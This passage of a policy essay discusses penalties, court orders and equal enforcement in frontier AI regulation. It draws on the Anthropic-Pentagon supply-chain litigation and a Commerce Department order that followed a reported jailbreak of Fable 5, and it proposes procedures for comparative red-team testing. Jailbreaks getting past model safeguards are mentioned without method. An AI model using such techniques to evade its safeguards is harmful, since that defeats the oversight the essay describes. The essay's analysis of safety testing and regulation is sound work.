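A fixed penalty can also be too harsh on a smaller company. The FRONTIER Act's large tier starts at $50 million in revenue over three years, or about $46,000 a day. For a developer near that threshold, $1 million a day would be 22 times its daily revenue. A penalty based on a percentage of worldwide revenue avoids most of this problem, but a laboratory with no revenue would owe nothing, so the law would also need a minimum based on spending. A court could then add the profit from the breach to the penalty.

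Congress could reduce the penalty for companies that report their own failures promptly and raise it steeply for those that conceal them. It could also require a named executive to certify each incident report and safety framework. A company may treat a fine as a business expense, but an executive who is personally liable for a knowingly false certificate has a strong reason to ask questions before signing. The FRONTIER Act already makes wilful violations of emergency orders a crime.

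### Court orders and reputation

A court order to take a model offline can cost a developer much more than a penalty. In June, Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days. If they had brought in a tenth of the company's revenue at July's rate, the shutdown would have cost about $320 million in sales, or 320 times California's maximum penalty for one violation. A developer that skips a test to release early also gains little if a judge orders the model offline until the test is finished.

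New York's original RAISE Act let the attorney general ask for an injunction, according to Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), but the amended penalty section mentions only financial penalties. The penalty section of California's SB 53 doesn't mention injunctions either. Attorneys general in both states might still get an injunction under general laws against illegal business practices, though a developer would argue that the legislature had chosen penalties as the only remedy.

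A federal statute should expressly let a judge order a developer to publish a missing report, admit an auditor or complete a test. If the developer still refused, the judge could suspend its model until it complied. The government would have to prove only the breach, which is far easier than proving that a catastrophe is near. The judge should still weigh the harm to customers, since taking a hospital's software offline over a late form would be disproportionate.

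The risk to their reputation may also deter companies, especially those preparing to sell shares. A developer that hides a serious break-in from investors could face lawsuits for far more than $1 million. Banks and hospitals may also stop buying from a supplier that has misled a regulator. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Transparency requirements work largely because companies want to protect their reputations.

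California keeps individual incident reports secret, so customers can't react to them. Publishing everything at once would make the company that looked hardest for incidents and reported them most honestly seem the most dangerous. The law could instead require officials to publish, 90 days after each report, the developer's name, a short description of the incident, and how long the developer took to report it. Customers could then distinguish a developer that reported a break-in within two days from one that waited three months.

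## Treating competing developers alike

Even when a law sets the same duties and penalties for every developer, officials can favour some of them in deciding which models to examine, how closely to look and when to act. The fullest public record of a developer claiming unequal treatment comes from Anthropic's dealings with the government since February. It includes two court rulings with conflicting conclusions about why officials acted.

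### Four meanings of equal treatment

Equal treatment can mean that companies face the same rule, take the same test, wait the same time, or get the same remedy when their models pose the same risk. Congress can write one rule for everyone in a sentence, but the test, the wait and the remedy depend on what officials do afterwards.

In this invented example, a statute requires both Alder, the large laboratory, and Birch, its rival with rich investors and no revenue, to submit new models for 21 days of testing. They submit equally capable models on 1 March, and testers find the same jailbreak in both.

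| | Alder | Birch | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 21 days of testing | 21 days of testing | Yes |
| Test | 12 testers, safeguards switched off | Three testers, query access only | No |
| Waiting time | Testing starts at once and ends on 22 March | Testing starts when Alder's ends and finishes on 12 April | No |
| Remedy | A week to repair the jailbreak | Immediate suspension | No |

Officials have followed the statute in both cases, yet Birch has lost three weeks and then its product.

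Identical treatment can also be unfair. If Alder's model could break into a power company's network and Birch's couldn't, officials should restrict Alder's more tightly. The more capable model may also take longer to test, since a tester who sees it break into a simple network will want to try harder ones. A workable definition of equal enforcement is that officials apply one published rule and comparable tests to every covered developer, and can point to a difference in risk whenever they restrict one company's model more tightly or delay it longer.

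### The supply-chain-risk litigation

The strongest evidence that part of the government treated Anthropic worse than its rivals comes from the company's dispute with the Pentagon, which began before Fable 5 existed as a product. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to drop two contractual limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree or be designated a supply chain risk. He warned that he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Claude as essential to national security. Anthropic didn't agree, and on 3 March he designated it under two statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts.

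In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier to national security than any other "black box" AI model. It instead cited a loss of trust, which it blamed partly on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin found that officials had retaliated against protected speech, denied the company due process and acted arbitrarily. On her findings, the Pentagon failed to apply the same remedy to the same risk, because it designated only Anthropic although it conceded that the technical risk was ordinary.

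The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1 on 25 September. That case involved a broader statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, whereas the statute in the California case refers to an "adversary". The majority held that manipulation needs no bad motive, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's concern that Claude might fail during an operation, because Anthropic had trained restrictions into the model and it had refused some tasks from government users. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop sabotage, not to punish an American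 company for openly building in safety restrictions.

Because the statutes differ, both courts could be right about what each one allows, but not about Hegseth's motive. The appeals court saw "no causal connection" between Anthropic's public statements and the designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) calls that finding inconsistent with Lin's. The majority thought Hegseth had acted because contract talks failed.

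On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's (2026) *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. No decision has been publicly reported since. Such requests rarely succeed, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's lawyers think the dissent and the conflict with the California court improve the odds. The designation the appeals court upheld remains in force, and the California court has permanently blocked the other, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*.

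The Pentagon's defenders say the dispute was about reliability. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its technology. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, and Lin agreed that the Pentagon could. But it doesn't explain why Hegseth also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. The government conceded that it had no statutory basis for that order.

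The appeals court's reading also creates a problem for any law on safeguards. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade group that filed a brief supporting Anthropic, quotes the majority as asking "*what* Anthropic does, not *why*". On that reading, a developer could lose defence contracts for training its model to refuse certain cyberattacks, even if a statute required it to. Congress could prevent this by exempting legally required safeguards from the definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon could still decline to buy a model that didn't suit its needs.

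### Whether officials singled Anthropic out in June

The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led Anthropic to switch both models off for everyone. Soon afterward, Just Security wrote that it was "not clear" why the department had chosen Anthropic's models over those of other American companies, and noted that some people suspected a link with the Pentagon's designation. Anthropic later gave them a further argument when it said that eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, had reproduced the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report. No public report describes a similar order against OpenAI.

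The list in Anthropic's account is mixed evidence on whether officials were targeting the company. Five of the eight models were Anthropic's own, and the department left those on sale too. If officials had mainly wanted to hurt Anthropic, they could have tried to restrict Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could also do everything in Amazon's report. They restricted only the two newest models, which suggests they were worried about what those models could do.

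They had some reason to be. Anthropic said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Fable 5 was more capable than any model it had made generally available. It has also said that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model. A gap in the safeguards around such a model may be more dangerous than the same gap around a weaker one, because an attacker who gets through can go on to harder tasks. Anthropic compared the models on the tasks in Amazon's report. The results can show that those tasks were ordinary, but they can't show by themselves what else the technique would have unlocked. Anthropic says the technique unlocked nothing unique to Mythos, but it chose the models and ran the tests itself, and no one independent has published a replication.

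Officials cited the jailbreak, Anthropic's response to their calls and the risk that foreign military intelligence would get access. These reasons were specific to the company but unrelated to its opinions. The Commerce Department is also separate from the Pentagon, and it lifted its restrictions within 18 days, once it was satisfied with the repair. Lin's findings about Hegseth's motives therefore don't automatically apply to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

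The Pentagon objected that Anthropic restricted its models too much, while Commerce objected that it restricted them too little. A government hostile to Anthropic might well object to whatever the company did, but the same complaints would arise without any hostility if military buyers wanted fewer limits and export officials wanted more.

The legal tool the department used also made the June order look as if it singled out its recipient. An "is informed" letter goes to one company at a time, so any developer that received one could ask why its competitors hadn't. Just Security pointed out that without broader AI regulation, the department may have had only one-off, private directives available.

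The public evidence shows unequal treatment in June but doesn't establish a hostile motive. Whether the difference was justified depends on what Amazon's technique unlocked in Fable 5 compared with what attackers could already get elsewhere. No public evidence shows that officials tried the technique on a competitor's model before they sent the letter. Such a test would have been useful to both them and Anthropic.

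### The contrast with GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the highest cyber level in its own safety framework. It began releasing the model two days later, and no public report describes an order against it. OpenAI had already done much of what officials might have demanded. It limited Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers and set the public version to refuse advanced cyber requests. These limits make the lack of a reported order seem less lenient compared with the treatment of Fable 5.

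Anthropic had done something similar by giving Mythos 5 only to selected partners and adding classifiers to Fable 5. The larger difference is that by 12 June somebody had shown officials a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic hadn't taken the model down when officials asked. Nothing comparable is publicly known about Astra. OpenAI also had the June order as a warning, and by September it had a government review process to use, though a vague one. Astra's "Critical" rating doesn't prove that it was the more dangerous model, because the rating comes from OpenAI's own scale and Anthropic uses a different one.

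GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, may be a better comparison. The universal jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks sounds worse than Amazon's finding, yet officials aren't publicly known to have restricted the model. It's fair to ask whether officials treated the two developers alike, but the public can't tell without knowing how much the jailbreak helped, whether officials heard about it and how fast OpenAI fixed it.

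### Inequality that nobody intends

Officials with no favourites could still treat companies unequally. CAISI has few testers, so when several developers finish models in the same month, some will wait longer or get a more hurried test. A developer that knows the testers well may also get an earlier place because it knows which of them to contact.

If officials judge companies by the number of known flaws in their models, cooperating with testers can count against a company. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic said that the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours red-teaming its two models before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic has since promised to provide government testers with its own staff and computing power. A developer that offers testers only a customer account and slow answers will probably have fewer known flaws, even if its model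 is worse.

Even well-staffed testers would have trouble giving every model the same test. The Batch's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that a score for Fable 5 without its classifiers describes a version the public can't use. A score with the classifiers on can go out of date whenever Anthropic adjusts them. If testers examine one company's model without its safeguards and another's with them, the first will look more dangerous for that reason alone. Testers should examine both versions of every model and record the date and settings.

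Outside reports are uneven too. A famous model attracts more attention than an obscure one, and a company with an easy way to submit jailbreaks receives more of them. Suppose each team that examines a model has a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw. If ten teams examine Alder's model and one examines Birch's, the chance that at least one team finds the flaw is about 65% for Alder and 10% for Birch.

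Competitors have the skill to find flaws in each other's models and a stake in what they find. Amazon was a large investor in Anthropic and a developer of rival models, and it sells access to Claude through its cloud business. The shutdown hurt Amazon's investment and its cloud customers but may have helped Amazon's own models. These interests make Amazon's motive hard to guess, and there is no public evidence that it reported the jailbreak to harm Anthropic. Even a true report can lead to unequal enforcement if nobody has checked the reporter's own products for the same flaw. A competitor could also report a flaw to a cabinet secretary instead of the developer's engineers, which may bring a much harsher response.

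Fixed compliance costs and review delays burden small companies more than large ones. A large developer can keep selling its existing model during a 21-day review, but a startup launching its first product has nothing else to sell. Congress could reduce these burdens with free government testing or lighter paperwork for small firms. It shouldn't excuse small firms from repairing a dangerous jailbreak, because attackers can exploit it regardless of the developer's size.

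### A procedure for enforcing the rules equally

Suppose a researcher reports that a prompt gets Alder's model to write working attacks on bank software. The steps below would make it harder for officials to treat Alder better or worse than its competitors.

Before any report arrives, the agency should publish what kinds of harm, and what severity score, can lead to a warning, a repair order or a request for suspension. Alder and its rivals would then know roughly what to expect. Fixed criteria would give the agency less flexibility, since developers may aim to stay just below a threshold and a new danger may not fit the categories. Officials could depart from the criteria in an unusual case, but they would have to explain why and treat later cases of the same kind the same way.

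**Testing comparable models.** Before the agency restricts Alder's model, it should test several others for the same problem. These should include the strongest available model from each large developer, a leading open-weight model and, if the reporter is a competitor, the reporter's own. A jailbreak written for one model may fail on another whose safeguards are no better, so testers should spend the same number of hours adapting it to each. They should also ask each model directly, without a jailbreak, since a rival model may do the same task without one.

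The test should go beyond the tasks in the report, for example by adding 15 harder tasks to five reported ones. If all the models can do the five but only Alder's can do most of the 15, Alder's jailbreak deserves a stricter response. If the other models do about as well as Alder's on all 20, taking only Alder's offline would protect hardly anyone. The jailbreak might still be harmful, and every model might need repair, so officials should then send the same repair order to all the developers in their jurisdiction.

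Testing five models on 20 tasks, with ten attempts at each, would take 1,000 runs. At half an hour a run, with 50 running at once, the runs would take about ten hours. If an expert spent five minutes checking each result, checking would take about 83 hours, or roughly a day for ten people. The agency would have to keep those experts available, and the law would have to let them test competitors' models despite terms of use that forbid it. An attack could happen during the testing, so if somebody is already using the jailbreak to cause serious harm, officials should be able to seek a short suspension first and finish the comparison while it lasts.

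Routine pre-release reviews should follow a fixed queue, which developers join when they submit a complete set of files. A random draw should set the order for those that submit on the same day. Each company should hold only one place at a time, so that it can't reserve places for unfinished models. If there are two testing teams, each needs 21 days per model, and four models arrive together, two developers will wait 42 days for testing to finish. The agency can avoid this by hiring enough testers for busy months, but it will then pay some of them to do little in quiet ones. Alternatively, it can end every developer's wait on day 21 and test some models less thoroughly. Urgent jailbreak reports need a separate queue, ordered by severity, or a dangerous finding could wait behind a harmless one.

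Before they act, officials should write an order that states the finding, the models compared, their results and the reason for treating one developer differently. In the Pentagon case, a four-page memorandum contained the government's entire rationale, and it came after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. In its notices to Congress, the government repeated that no less intrusive measure was available but discussed no alternatives. Written reasons take time and give the company something to challenge in court, and officials may have to keep part of them classified. In an emergency, one page could be enough on the first day, with the full version due within a week.

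An official who is negotiating a contract with a developer, owns its shares or is looking for a job with a rival should not judge its model. According to Judge Lin's order in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Emil Michael wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment of Anthropic while negotiating the disputed contract with the company, although the Pentagon's own rules assigned the assessment to its intelligence under secretary. The day after the designation became final, Michael told Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. Strict rules on conflicts will leave a small agency short of experts, so it should arrange in advance to borrow some from national laboratories.

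**The agency should publish a log of serious reports.** Each entry should give the model, the dates of the report and the decision, whether the reporter was a competitor or investor, which other models the agency tested, and what it did. The agency could delay an entry until the developer has repaired the flaw, and omit the technique used to exploit it. The log would embarrass developers, including honest ones that report their own failures, so it should show who reported each flaw. It would become more useful slowly, as cases accumulated. If officials suspended Alder's models after two of three serious findings and Birch's after none of two, the difference might be due to bias or chance. Readers would need to look at the reasons for each decision, and could use the log to choose which cases to compare.

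### Legal claims open to a company treated worse

A company that thinks officials have favoured a rival can argue that the agency acted arbitrarily, violated equal protection, or retaliated against speech. All three claims face serious obstacles, especially when the government cites national security.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a court can set aside an agency's decision if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or contradicted its own evidence, the Supreme Court explained in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). An agency also has to explain why it treats similar cases differently. In *Melody Music v. FCC* (1965), the Federal Communications Commission had refused to renew the licence of a radio station whose owners had produced rigged quiz shows, but renewed the licences of NBC, which broadcast them. The appeals court in Washington sent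 the case back because the commission hadn't explained the difference. A developer could make the same argument if officials suspended its model but took no action against a rival's model with the same flaw.

An agency accused of treating competitors unequally can often answer by giving a reason for the difference. *Moog Industries v. FTC* (1958) also makes such a challenge harder to win. A car-parts maker ordered to stop discriminatory pricing asked for a delay until its competitors faced similar orders. The Supreme Court left that choice to the Federal Trade Commission unless it had clearly abused its discretion. A company also can't easily make an agency pursue its rival, because *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) generally keeps courts from reviewing a decision not to enforce.

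A more basic problem with an order like the one in June is that the Export Control Reform Act exempts most actions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on court review. A company could still argue that the department had violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers, but probably not that it had merely reasoned badly. A new AI statute should state that ordinary court review applies.

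The company's equal protection claim is called a "class of one" claim because the company doesn't need to belong to a group that suffers discrimination. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from a homeowner before connecting her to the water supply, though it had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue because she alleged that the village had intentionally treated her differently from people in the same position, without a rational reason. Under the Fifth Amendment, much the same standard applies to federal officials.

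Courts usually require the people or companies a plaintiff compares itself with to be very similar to it, and a leading developer may have no close equal. If Anthropic compared itself with OpenAI, the government would reply that GPT-5.5 was a weaker model than Fable 5. That would probably be a rational reason for treating them differently, even if a better-informed official would have decided otherwise. *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008) narrowed the claim by barring class-of-one suits by public employees. The Court reasoned that some decisions depend on individual judgment, like a police officer's choice to stop one speeding driver among many. Lower courts disagree about how far that reasoning extends to regulators. Published criteria would help a company because they leave officials less room to say that each case depends on judgment.

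To prove retaliation, the company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. Under *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle* (1977), the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) helps companies because the Supreme Court held that officials can't use their power over businesses to punish or suppress views they dislike.

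Lin found unusually direct evidence of motive. Trump had called Anthropic's staff "Leftwing nut jobs" in the post that cut the company off, and the Pentagon's memorandum listed Anthropic's public statements among the reasons to distrust it. The appeals court still ruled against Anthropic on speech because it accepted the contract dispute as the real cause. A company will have much less evidence of retaliation if officials don't voice their hostility. Anthropic would also have a harder time proving retaliation over the June order, since the government could cite a reported jailbreak.

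Judicial deference to the government makes these cases even harder. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's determination was reasonable, and said courts should read an ambiguous law in the government's favour because of national security concerns. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that when the same court refused emergency relief in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the military's needs during a conflict. A loss that a court considers contained might still put a startup with one product out of business.

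Winning in court may not help much either. A court that finds a decision badly explained often sends it back, and the agency can then reach the same result with better reasons. The Administrative Procedure Act doesn't allow damages for lost sales. Rulings can also take months, and Lin's came almost six months after the designation.

Congress could make a justified claim of unequal treatment easier to prove. If a company showed that a competitor's model had produced the same dangerous result, the statute could require the government to hand over its comparison tests and explain the difference in treatment to a judge within ten days. Companies would sometimes use this right to delay an order they deserved, so the order should stay in force during those ten days unless the judge suspended it.
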